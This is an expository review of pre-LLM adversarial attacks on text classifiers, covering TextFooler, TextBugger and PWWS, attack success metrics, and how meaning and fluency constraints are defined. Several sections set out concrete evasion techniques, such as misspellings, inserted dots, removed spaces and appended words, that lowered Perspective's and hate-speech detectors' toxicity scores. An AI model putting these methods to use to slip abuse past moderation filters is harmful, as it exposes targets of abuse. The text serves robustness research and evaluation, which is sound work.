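# Meaning and fluency constraints in adversarial attacks on text classifiers before large language models

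## What an adversarial text is and how an attack on a classifier works

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or acceptable for an online comment. An adversarial example is a text that the classifier labelled correctly, changed so that the classifier gets it wrong even though the correct label is supposed to be the same. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of attacks, gives the example of a sentiment classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", it rates the phrase negative with 100% confidence.

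An attack is a program that searches for such changes, and the model it works against is the target classifier. People build attacks to find out how easily a classifier fails and to collect examples for retraining it. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) trace the first attack on neural networks for text to Jia and Liang (2017). The vocabulary and early methods came from research on images, but with text it is harder to know that the correct answer is still the same after a change.

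### The tasks, the datasets and the classifiers

Attack papers often test sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a review is favourable, on three collections. MR (Movie Review) contains single sentences from film reviews, the longest of which has 51 words according to *Sent2Matrix* (2021). IMDB contains whole film reviews. Yelp polarity contains customer reviews, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. The Yelp set and the usual version of AG News both come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). Classifiers sort AG News articles into world news, sport, business, or science and technology.

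An entailment classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained these labels to their crowdworkers with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." If that is true, "There are animals outdoors" must also be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true (contradiction). Their dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 such pairs, nearly all based on photo captions. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected another 433,000 pairs, called MultiNLI, from ten genres, including telephone calls,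 travel guides and fiction. Half of the MultiNLI test data is "matched", meaning it comes from the five genres used in the training data, and the other half is "mismatched" and comes from the remaining five.

The "correct answer" in SNLI and MultiNLI test data is a majority vote. When Bowman and colleagues gave about a tenth of their SNLI pairs to four more annotators each, all five labels agreed on only 58% of the pairs, and a single annotator matched the majority label 89% of the time. Williams and colleagues got almost the same figures for MultiNLI. Annotators therefore disagree somewhat about the right label even before an attack changes the text, so anyone who asks people to label attacked texts also needs their labels for the originals to compare.

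Toxicity classifiers flag abusive comments, so the obvious attacker is somebody who wants to get an insult past the filter. None of the six datasets above covers this task. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where just adding full stops and spaces lowered the scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service.

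The lengths in the following table are averages from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack. The last column gives the accuracy of the paper's BERT classifier on the unchanged texts.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | BERT accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | sentiment, one sentence | 20 | 86.0% |
| IMDB | sentiment, whole review | 215 | 90.9% |
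| Yelp polarity | sentiment, whole review | 152 | 97.0% |
| AG News | topic | 43 | 94.2% |
| SNLI | entailment | 8 | 89.4% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | entailment | 11 | 85.1% |

The 8 words for SNLI must refer to the hypothesis alone, since Bowman and colleagues report an average of 14.1 words per premise and 8.3 per hypothesis. In the SNLI examples that Jin and colleagues print, the attack rewrites the hypothesis and leaves the premise unchanged. One changed word is therefore an eighth of the text that the attack can change, compared with less than half a per cent in an IMDB review.

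Attacks throughout this literature target two kinds of classifier, LSTMs and BERT. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary, which its last layer turns into a score for each label. Jin and colleagues used a small one, with a single two-directional layer of 150 units. The version of BERT they attacked was far larger, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters. BERT is first trained as a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words around them. Researchers then train it further on labelled examples of the specific task. On the MR sentences, the LSTM classified 80.7% correctly and BERT 86.0%.

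### Why a text cannot change invisibly

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make an image classifier err by changing a picture in a way people could hardly perceive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote the changed picture as $\tilde{x} = x + \eta$ with the single limit $\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

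Their explanation is that many small changes add up. Suppose part of the classifier multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and sums the results, and let $m$ be the average magnitude of the weights. If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays at $\epsilon$, so changes too small to see can have a large effect in a large image.

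The limit $\epsilon$ caps how much an attack can change a picture. It also keeps the correct label the same, because a changed picture that looks identical to the original still shows the same thing. Work on images still relies on this. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the original and adversarial pictures as seemingly identical to the human eye.

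Text has no counterpart to $\epsilon$, because a word cannot move by 0.007 towards another word. Classifiers turn words into vectors (lists of numbers), and an attacker can change a vector slightly, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, the new vector may match no word. The smallest real edit is one character, and a reader can see it. The nearest thing to an exception is a homoglyph, a character that looks like another, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a"; Morris and colleagues include such swaps in TextAttack. Readers can see when an attack replaces a whole word, and a single word can reverse what a sentence says, so somebody has to decide which visible changes are acceptable.

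### A goal and a list of constraints

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, offered a definition general enough to cover nearly all of these attacks. Let $F$ be the target classifier and $x$ a text that it labels correctly. The attack looks for a changed text $x_{adv}$ such that

$$G(F, x_{adv}) \ \text{ holds, and } \ C_i(x, x_{adv}) \ \text{ holds for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

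$G$ is the goal, a yes-or-no test on the classifier's output. An untargeted attack meets the goal when the classifier gives the changed text any wrong label, while a targeted attack meets it only when the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The two goals are the same when the task has only two labels. Each $C_i$ is a constraint, a yes-or-no test that compares the changed text with the original.

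This definition does not include the correct label of $x_{adv}$. The attack assumes that the original's label still applies, and only the constraints support that assumption. If they allow a text whose meaning has flipped, the attack counts as a success even though the classifier was right. The formula in Jin and colleagues illustrates this risk. They want people to give the text the same label, people to find the meaning the same, and the language to look natural and grammatical. But the formula replaces all three requirements with one similarity score. It requires only that $F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X)$ and $\mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \ge \epsilon$, where a program computes the score $\mathrm{Sim}$ and $\epsilon$ is now a minimum.

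Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates the constraint. A semantics constraint requires the altered text to keep the original meaning, so "a winter's day" fails. A grammaticality constraint forbids new grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee". An overlap constraint limits how far the two texts differ as strings of characters, for example by setting a maximum edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The version that fails this constraint garbles "compare" and spells "summer" as "5umm3r". A non-suspicion constraint, called naturalness in other papers, requires that readers not suspect the text was altered. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is grammatical,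 but it fails because "gonna", first recorded in 1806, looks odd beside "thee".

A text can easily meet one of these demands and fail another. Changing "summer" to "winter" takes four character substitutions and breaks no rule of grammar, but it changes the meaning of the line. A low count of changed characters or words is therefore weak evidence that the meaning has been preserved.

The constraints that apply depend on the situation. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a detector needs it to stay grammatical. People who download a pirated PDF may know that the uploader altered the file and not mind as long as the content is intact, so the text doesn't need to read naturally. Morris and colleagues also note that a sentence may seem normal in a kindergartner's homework but suspicious in an academic paper.

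An attack may have to check hundreds of changed texts for a single original, far too many to show to people, so it needs scores. The usual score for meaning is cosine similarity. A model represents each word as a vector, or a sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into one vector, and the score for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

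The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constraint sets a minimum similarity, which the attack's designer picks. Some papers set a maximum distance instead. For vectors of length 1, Morris and colleagues show that $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, so either kind of threshold can be converted into the other. For example, a maximum squared distance of 0.5 is the same as a minimum cosine of 0.75. Whether two texts with a high cosine also mean the same to a reader has to be tested separately.

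### The loop

TextAttack, by Morris and colleagues, breaks 16 published attacks into the same four components: a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation that generates possible changes, and a search method for choosing what to try next.

1. The search method picks a word, often the one that matters most to the classifier's current answer.
2. The transformation supplies the candidate set, the words that the attack may put in its place. For "perfect" these might be "spotless", "ideal" and "complete".
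3. The constraints throw out some candidates, for example because the new sentence scores too low on similarity to the original.
4. The attack sends each surviving version to the classifier and records the label and the confidence scores.
5. If some version meets the goal, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the version that did most to lower the score of the correct label and goes back to the first step. When it runs out of words to change, it gives up on this text.

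Some search methods keep many versions at once, but they still propose, filter and query. Trying every version is infeasible, because ten candidates for each of the 20 words in an average MR sentence give $11^{20}$ versions, roughly $7 \times 10^{20}$. The filter in step 3 also affects how hard the search is, since looser constraints leave more versions to choose from.

The loop above requires only black-box access, which means the attacker can send texts to the model and get answers back. In Jin and colleagues' version, the attacker knows nothing of the model's architecture, parameters or training data, and sees only its predictions and confidence scores. An attacker with white-box access can also look inside the model. The most useful information there is its gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input and so help identify the words worth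 replacing. Jin and colleagues' black-box attacker still gets a fair amount of information, because confidence scores are included. If a service returned only a label, the fifth step would have nothing to rank by until the label flipped.

### Attack success rate and after-attack accuracy

Papers report the outcome in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a change that flips the prediction and passes its own constraints. The after-attack accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set once every successful change is in place. If $A_0$ is the accuracy before the attack and $A_1$ the accuracy after it,

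$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}.$$

Jin and colleagues report that their attack took BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR. Out of 1,000 sentences, BERT got 860 right at the start and 115 at the end, so the attack succeeded on 745 of 860, which is 86.6%. The other 140 sentences BERT had got wrong anyway. They pull down the after-attack accuracy and play no part in the success rate. (The table in TextAttack has 86.7% for the same result, presumably a difference of rounding.)

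Converting after-attack accuracy to success rate is a quick check on a paper's arithmetic, and sometimes on its wording. Jin and colleagues describe their success rate as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of adversarial examples. If an adversarial example is by definition a text that the classifier gets wrong, that ratio is always 100%. Their figures instead fit the formula above. The LSTM's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.8% to 0.3%, which gives the 99.7% success rate they report. Converting also helps when comparing papers, because the same after-attack accuracy can correspond to different success rates. An after-attack accuracy of 11.5% means a success rate of 86.6% against a classifier that began at 86.0%, but only 80.8% against one that began at 60%.

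Both figures are computed without a human reader. A change counts if its scores meet the thresholds the attack's designers chose. Researchers later showed such texts to people, who found that many had changed in meaning or looked altered.

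## Deciding what must stay the same in sentiment, entailment and toxicity tasks

The constraints on an attack are supposed to keep the correct label unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues found that few of the attacks they surveyed addressed this. The care required varies by task because sentiment, entailment and toxicity labels depend on different aspects of the text.

### Label and meaning can come apart

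A sentiment label depends only on whether the writer approves. If an attack turns "the acting is superb" into "the music is superb", the sentence makes a different claim but is still praise, so a classifier that labels it negative is wrong. A test of sentiment classifiers can therefore allow some changes of meaning, but not in the words that carry the opinion. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler replaced "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the new phrase negative.

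Entailment tasks leave less room for changing words. Jin and colleagues, who built TextFooler, give the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running", which the premise entails. If the attack changes the hypothesis to "a girl is running", the kid may be a boy, so the correct label becomes "neutral" and a classifier that switches to it is right.

The problem is that "girl" is narrower than "kid". A broader word such as "person" would have been safe, because a premise that entails "a kid is running" also entails "a person is running". For contradiction, the narrower word is the safe one. A premise that rules out "a kid is running" also rules out "a girl is running", but it may leave open whether an adult is running, so "person" could change the correct answer to neutral. When the original answer is neutral, a change in either direction can alter it. Cosine similarity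 is the same in both directions, so requiring a minimum similarity does not separate safe replacements from unsafe ones. Human judges can tell them apart if they see the premise as well as the changed hypothesis.

Jin and colleagues had people label original texts and their changed versions, using 100 changed texts per dataset. The labels for the two versions matched for 92% of the MR film-review sentences and 85% of the SNLI pairs. One would expect lower agreement on SNLI, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. The MR texts came from an attack on an LSTM and the SNLI texts from an attack on BERT, and about one in nine individual annotator labels differs from the majority even on unchanged SNLI pairs.

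Keeping the meaning is usually the stricter of the two demands, but Morris and colleagues describe a task where it isn't enough. If a classifier has to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" may keep a passage's meaning but change its class. The same goes for any label that depends on style. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, mention a program that rewrites social media posts so that a classifier assigns the writer a chosen gender, while preserving meaning and fluency. If people also guess the new gender, the program has worked as intended but has not produced an adversarial example.

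### Misspelled insults and Google's Perspective

Someone who sends abuse needs the target to understand it, but the target can understand an insult even when the spelling is noticeably odd. The early studies of toxicity classifiers therefore kept the abusive message but let the text look tampered with.

Researchers attacking toxicity classifiers most often targeted Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. Its developers took millions of comments from publishers and had panels of ten people rate them from "very toxic" to "very healthy". They define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make somebody leave the discussion. In 2017 *The New York Times* planned to have Perspective screen all its reader comments and flag the abusive ones for human moderators.

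On 24 February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues typed altered versions of nine sample phrases into Perspective's public demonstration page. They changed the toxic words by hand, doubling a letter, swapping two letters, putting a full stop inside the word or putting spaces between all its letters. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. They define an adversarial example as a text that contains the same highly abusive language as the original but gets a much lower score. They had no readers confirm that the abuse survived, though almost anyone would recognise "stupid" in "st.upid". With nine handmade examples and no success rate, the paper shows that such texts exist but gives little evidence of how often an attack would work. A spelling that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an abuser could keep a list of effective spellings.

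Hosseini and colleagues also tried the reverse, inserting "not" to negate the insult. This one-word edit changes the correct label, but "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" still scored 84%, against 91% for the original.

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested the same nine phrases in *All You Need is "Love"* and added their own attack, which removes every space and puts the word "love" at the end. The table shows five of the phrases, all scored from 0 to 1.

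| Change by Hosseini and colleagues | Original, 2017 | Changed, 2017 | Changed, 2018 | No spaces plus "love", 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" to "idiiot" | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| "stupid" to "st.upid" (climate phrase) | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| "stupid" and "ignorant" to "st.upid" and "ig.norant" | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| "stupid" to "stuipd" | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
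| "moron" to "mo.ron" | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Perspective labelled comments scoring below 0.40 as unlikely to be considered toxic. By 2018 only one of the nine misspelled phrases still scored below that threshold, and Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that Google had updated the model. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) reports that the altered phrases now get high toxicity scores. A claim that an attack defeats a commercial service therefore needs a date, and anyone relying on it should rerun the examples.

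Defenders can also repair the text before scoring it. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes a program that restores altered spellings to the original words before passing the text to Perspective, which then largely gives the score it would have given the unaltered insult. Hosseini and colleagues had already suggested spell-checking, but warned that it might cause more false alarms.

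### Hate-speech detectors and the effort a reader will make

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers, trained on Wikipedia comments and tweets, and ran six automatic attacks on the hateful texts in each test set. They assumed that the sender mainly wants to get the message across, "even if this required some effort" from the reader. This is a much weaker requirement than making the text look untouched, so it allows much cruder changes.

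Two of the attacks change the spelling. One swaps two letters inside a word but keeps the first and last in place, because psychologists had found that readers cope better when only the middle letters are out of order. The other replaces letters with numbers, as in the internet slang leetspeak. Two more insert or remove spaces. The remaining two leave the hateful text unchanged and add 10 to 50 harmless words after it, taken either from a list of common English words or from the non-hateful part of the training data.

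Removing spaces did the most damage. Five of the seven classifiers use whole words from a fixed vocabulary and treat everything else as one "unknown" word, so a comment without spaces becomes a single unknown word, whatever it contains. Gröndahl and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful texts that a classifier finds with the share of flagged texts that are hateful. The LSTM's score fell from 0.70 to 0.00. The scores of the two classifiers that use short runs of characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56. Retraining on altered texts repaired much of the damage from misspellings and appended words, but did almost nothing to help the word-based classifiers with missing spaces.

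Gröndahl and colleagues argue that people can still read the altered text, but none of their tests involved human subjects. They cite published experiments on jumbled letters and leetspeak, and reason that English sentences without spaces are seldom ambiguous. Their claim is easy to believe for a short insult with "love" added at the end. It is less obvious for a long comment, which people may not bother to decode, and the Wikipedia comments in their data average 84 words.

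Appending words to a text can affect its toxicity and its sentiment differently, which matters for any constraint. One abusive clause is enough to make an ordinary comment hateful, and adding pleasant material to a hateful comment need not make it acceptable. A classifier that weighs the whole text can miss the abuse if there are enough harmless words to outweigh it. In a film review, by contrast, twenty words of added praise might change the review's actual verdict.

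Tweets in these datasets average about 20 words, so the appended material can be longer than the original. A limit on edit distance would reject such a text even though it still contains the abuse word for word. For toxicity, the size of an edit is poor evidence of whether the label changed, since a small edit can remove the insult, as the inserted "not" did.

An attack on a toxicity classifier helps an abuser only when it gets a toxic comment classified as harmless, while getting a polite comment flagged may just annoy its writer. Jin and colleagues found a similar imbalance with fake news. Their attack, TextFooler, could easily make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much less easily make it label a fake article as real, which is what someone spreading fake news would need. A success rate pooled over both labels can hide this difference, so a paper that claims a security threat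 should separately report the success rate in the direction that helps an attacker.

The correct label for the original text also depends on how the task is defined. Gröndahl and colleagues tested five two-class models on tweets that people had marked as offensive but not hateful. Four of the models classified most of these tweets as hate, and the fifth did not, mainly because its small vocabulary lacked many of the words. Perspective showed a similar pattern, scoring "You are great" at 0.03 but 0.82 with a common swearword before "great". If an attack misspells that swearword and the score drops, it has fooled the classifier if toxicity includes all swearing, but has corrected an error if the task is to detect hate speech. Evaluators therefore have to settle the definition before asking people whether the label stayed the same.

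### TextBugger adds synonyms and human readers

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) combined misspellings with word replacement in *TextBugger* and tested the attack on sentiment and toxicity tasks. They require the changed text to be "utility-preserving", meaning that human readers still understand the original meaning. Their formula expresses this requirement as a minimum similarity score, as TextFooler's did a little later.

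The attack follows the usual loop of picking a word, trying changes and querying the classifier. For each word it generates five changes, which the paper calls bugs:

- a space inside the word ("f oolish")
- a deleted letter ("folish")
- two neighbouring letters swapped ("fooilsh")
- a character that looks similar or sits next to the right one on the keyboard ("fo0lish")
- a different word with a similar vector ("silly")

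In one published example of an attack on Perspective, the changes include replacing a swearword with "shti" and "hell" with "helled". The classification went from 92% toxic to 78% non-toxic. The altered text is clearly not careful writing, but it still reads as angry.

Unlike the two earlier studies, the TextBugger study included human readers, who according to the abstract correctly recognised 94.9% of the adversarial texts. This is good evidence that the texts remain understandable, but weaker evidence that they look normal. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) review such evaluations in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They list 297 participants for TextBugger, by far the most among the attack papers they compare, and note that it assessed the naturalness only of single words, not whole sentences.

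The five bugs also involve two different kinds of imperceptibility. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates visual imperceptibility, where the new text looks almost like the old one, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. Changing "foolish" to "fo0lish" is meant to be visually imperceptible, while changing it to "silly" is meant to preserve the meaning. A reader comparing both versions will spot "silly" at once, but a reader who sees only the new version is more likely to notice "fo0lish". A single figure for all five bugs combines results for both kinds.

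Later work moved closer to what people actually type. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) extracts altered spellings from real online text and uses them both to attack classifiers and to defend them. This removes one doubt about the earlier attacks by showing that at least some people write this way on their own. The full dictionary of alterations is unpublished, but access is offered case by case. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested Perspective after a major update, using a new benchmark of toxic language that had previously gone undetected. They found "troubling shortcomings" in a number of categories, so repairing old misspellings had evidently not solved the wider problem.

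### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

Researchers disagree about whether these visibly altered texts should count. Zhang and colleagues think they are a poor way to attack a real system because people and grammar checkers can easily spot invalid words and broken syntax. They accept such texts for retraining a classifier, but ask that a practical attack be imperceptible, grammatical and faithful to the original meaning. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still requires that people not easily notice the change, but uses automatic scores in place of human readers, who are slow and expensive.

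Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had argued for starting somewhere else. Their paper deals mainly with images, and it asks what a real attacker wants, what that attacker can do and who will look at the result. They distinguish five sets of rules, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. The attacker gets a given input and may change it only in ways that no person can detect.
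2. The attacker gets a given input and may change it visibly as long as the content survives.
3. The attacker may produce any input that looks genuine to a person.
4. The attacker may produce any input that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement.
5. The attacker may produce anything at all.

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match works under the second rule and has to preserve the content. As with a pirated PDF, the viewers are in effect on the attacker's side and will put up with cropping or a large border. Someone who posts compromising pictures of another person also has to preserve the content, but the viewers are neutral. A spammer works under the fourth rule and can write a new message from scratch, so there may be no original to compare it with. The third rule fits a recording that gives a voice assistant a hidden command while its owner is listening, although Gilmer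 and colleagues admit that this case needs some extra assumptions.

Gilmer and colleagues could find no compelling real case for the first rule. They grant that a less noticeable change can help, for instance because the attacker can deny it or use it for longer, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change is free to try a visible one. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had used the limit $\epsilon$ on changes to an image in a 2014 paper with Shlens and Szegedy. Gilmer and colleagues say that the three intended this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

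In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier will get the input wrong anyway. An abuser who has no particular wording in mind can do this by trying different insults until one gets through. The attack success rate leaves out such texts because it measures only how often altering a message that the filter caught gets it through. It therefore doesn't show how easily abuse gets past the filter overall.

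*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) applies this kind of reasoning to text and reverses the usual ranking of attacks. It calls synonym and paraphrase attacks implausible for spam and social media, because users could find the right replacements only if they knew the training data or how the model works, or had unrestricted access to its predictions. Misspellings require none of that, as long as people can still decipher the message. The argument about access is too strong for Perspective, whose demonstration page in 2017 gave anyone a score for any phrase. It is more convincing for a platform that deletes comments without giving a score.

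Chen and colleagues also argued, in 2022, that real attackers have no need to be imperceptible. According to *Human-Interpretable Adversarial Prompt Attack on Large Language Models with Situational Context* (2024), they built a security-oriented dataset called Advbench and an attack called ROCKET, which uses simple rules of thumb to imitate real attackers. Advbench covers disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information. *Q-FAKER* (2025) runs its attack on Advbench but still rates the quality of the results by sentence similarity, perplexity and the number of new grammatical errors. Text such as "st.upid" would tend to score poorly on measures of fluency and grammar, even though a real abuser might send it.

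Dyrmishi and colleagues defend the stricter view that altered text must both keep its label and read naturally, at least when it is aimed at people. Hate speech, phishing messages and fake news all have to work on a human reader after they get past the classifier. A hateful comment fails if readers no longer see the hatred in it, and a phishing email fails if its vocabulary and grammar are so awkward that the recipient suspects a computer wrote it. They also give the example of an altered fake news item that would hardly convince anyone because it contains the invented name "Donald Hobo". In their survey, the word-replacement attacks often failed to preserve either the label or naturalness. They left out character-level attacks, reasoning that people notice them easily and spell-checkers can reverse them.

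The two sides mostly have different attackers in mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues are right that phishing and fake news depend on trust, which a reader who suspects tampering is unlikely to give. Their case is weaker for hate speech. The target has to recognise the abuse but doesn't have to believe the text is unaltered, so "id.iot" still offends. An insult might lose some force if it seemed to come from a bot, though that would need testing.

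The possibility that spelling repair will undo the attack is a better objection to misspelled abuse than the possibility that readers will find it suspicious. An earlier paper by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, counts an attack as realistic only if the attacker can make the change, the change largely keeps the meaning and seems plausible to people, and it survives any cleaning the system does before classification. On this basis, the paper treats TextFooler as realistic and the misspelling attack DeepWordBug as unrealistic, the opposite of the ranking in *From Hero to Zéroe*. Whether misspelled abuse survives cleaning depends on the filter, and an evaluator can test this by running the altered texts through the platform's own spelling repair.

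Anyone who designs an attack, or reads a claim about one, can therefore start by considering the recipient. The table below lists the requirements for the situations discussed so far. The first three rows involve no attacker, only a researcher who wants to know how reliable the classifier is.

| Situation | Who reads the changed text | What must stay the same | Must it look unaltered? |
|---|---|---|---|
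| Testing a sentiment classifier | people who label it | whether the writer approves | only if the claim is about ordinary reviews |
| Testing an entailment classifier | people who label it with the premise in view | the relation between premise and hypothesis | only if the claim is about ordinary sentences |
| Testing a classifier of period style | people who know the period | the style that decides the label, even if a synonym would keep the meaning | only if the claim is about ordinary passages |
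| Getting abuse past a filter | the target | the abusive message, which the target can recover with some effort | no, but it must survive spelling repair |
| Phishing or fake news | someone the sender wants to deceive | the false claim or request | yes |
| Spam advertising | possible customers | the advertisement, in any wording | only as far as customers need to trust it |
| Sharing pirated material | people who want it | the content | no |

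## Taking replacement words from dictionaries and word vectors

The first attacks that replaced whole words took synonyms either from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, or from word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together. Both sources supply candidate replacements for a word without regard to the sentence around it, which causes most of the failures described below.

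### WordNet and PWWS

WordNet divides each word into senses, or distinct meanings. Each sense has a synonym set, which lists the words that can express it, so a word with several senses belongs to several synonym sets.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, use the film review "I highly recommend it" to explain the difficulty. "Recommend" can mean to express a good opinion of something, in which case the synonym set is "recommend" and "commend". It can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home during a pandemic, and then the set is "recommend", "urge" and "advocate". The reviewer is expressing a good opinion, so "commend" is the only replacement that fits.

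Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, built an attack called PWWS that makes no such distinction. It pools the synonym sets of all senses. If the word $w$ has $m$ senses with synonym sets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, the candidate set is

$$L(w) = (S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_m) \setminus \{w\}.$$

For "recommend" this gives "commend", "urge" and "advocate", so two of the three candidates belong to the wrong sense. PWWS then tries each candidate in the text and proposes the one that most reduces the classifier's probability for the correct label:

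$$w^* = \arg\max_{w' \in L(w)} \left[ P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x') \right],$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $x$ the original text and $x'$ the text with $w'$ in place of $w$. Nothing in this rule favours "commend". If "urge" lowers the probability further, the review becomes "I highly urge it". Most readers would still take that as praise, so the sentiment label survives, but the meaning has shifted and the sentence sounds wrong. Even "I highly commend it" is a little odd, which shows that a word from the right sense can still read unnaturally.

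WordNet has no synonyms for many names, so PWWS can also replace a named entity, such as a person, place or number, with another of the same type that is typical of a different class. For negative film reviews, the replacement number was 7, the most frequent number in the positive ones. One published example changes "i gave this movie 1/10" to "i gave this movie 7", and the classifier switches from negative to positive with 90% confidence. The rest of the review still condemns the film, but the reviewer's plainest statement of opinion now looks like a fairly good mark. The rule makes such changes in meaning more likely because it selects entities associated with the wrong label.

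Some ordinary synonym swaps also affect the opinion a review expresses. Ren and colleagues show a favourable review in which "funny as hell" becomes "laughable as hell", and another in which "a great show" becomes "a big show". The first change can turn praise into mockery and the second removes the praise, although both reviews contain other favourable remarks. Other swaps work well, such as "atomic" for "nuclear" in a news report and "uproarious" for "hilarious" in a review.

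WordNet has two advantages. People compiled its synonym sets, so a word's opposites do not end up among its candidates. It also records which sense each synonym belongs to, so researchers can check an attack's replacements afterwards.

### How often PWWS used the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee made this check on AG News articles, using a published collection of texts that other researchers had produced by running PWWS against a BERT classifier. The attack succeeded on 57.25% of the articles it tried to change, giving 4,140 adversarial texts with 26,600 replaced words, or about six per text.

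Chiang and Lee used a program from the language-processing library NLTK to predict which WordNet sense each replaced word had in its sentence. They then compared the replacement with the synonym set of that sense, the sets of the word's other senses, and other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" or "recommendation". Their paper gives two slightly different counts for the same 26,600 words.

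| Type of replacement | Count in the main text | Count in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| synonym in the right sense | 5,398 (20.2%) | 4,319 (16.2%) |
| synonym in a wrong sense | 20,055 (75.4%) | 19,467 (73.2%) |
| another form of the same word | about 3.8% | 1,026 (3.9%) |
| none of these | not listed | 1,788 (6.7%) |

On either count, roughly three quarters of the replacements came from a wrong sense. The appendix gives shares between 70% and 75% for attacks on three other classifiers.

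The output is easy to recognise. One headline, "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides", became "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Each new word is a synonym for one sense of the old word. "Yield" can replace "grant" in the sense of granting a point in an argument, and "bailiwick" can replace "study" in the sense of a field of study. Further on, "A company" became "amp company", evidently because "A" is also the abbreviation for ampere. The new words are all in the dictionary, so a spell-checker would not flag any of them.

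The problem comes mainly from the pooled candidate set. Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with several simpler attacks that also used WordNet, and two of those turned "a small love story" into "a belittled honey taradiddle". PWWS flipped the classifier's label for the same review with one replacement, changing "1/10" to "7". Replacing fewer words keeps more of the original text intact, but the remaining replacements can still be wrong.

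The version of PWWS also matters, because the researchers who made the collection used the one in TextAttack. Its code imports the WordNet swap and only two constraints, which stop the attack from changing a word twice or changing common function words. Neither constraint checks whether a replacement preserves the meaning of the text. The audit therefore measures the WordNet step and apparently leaves out the swaps of names and numbers.

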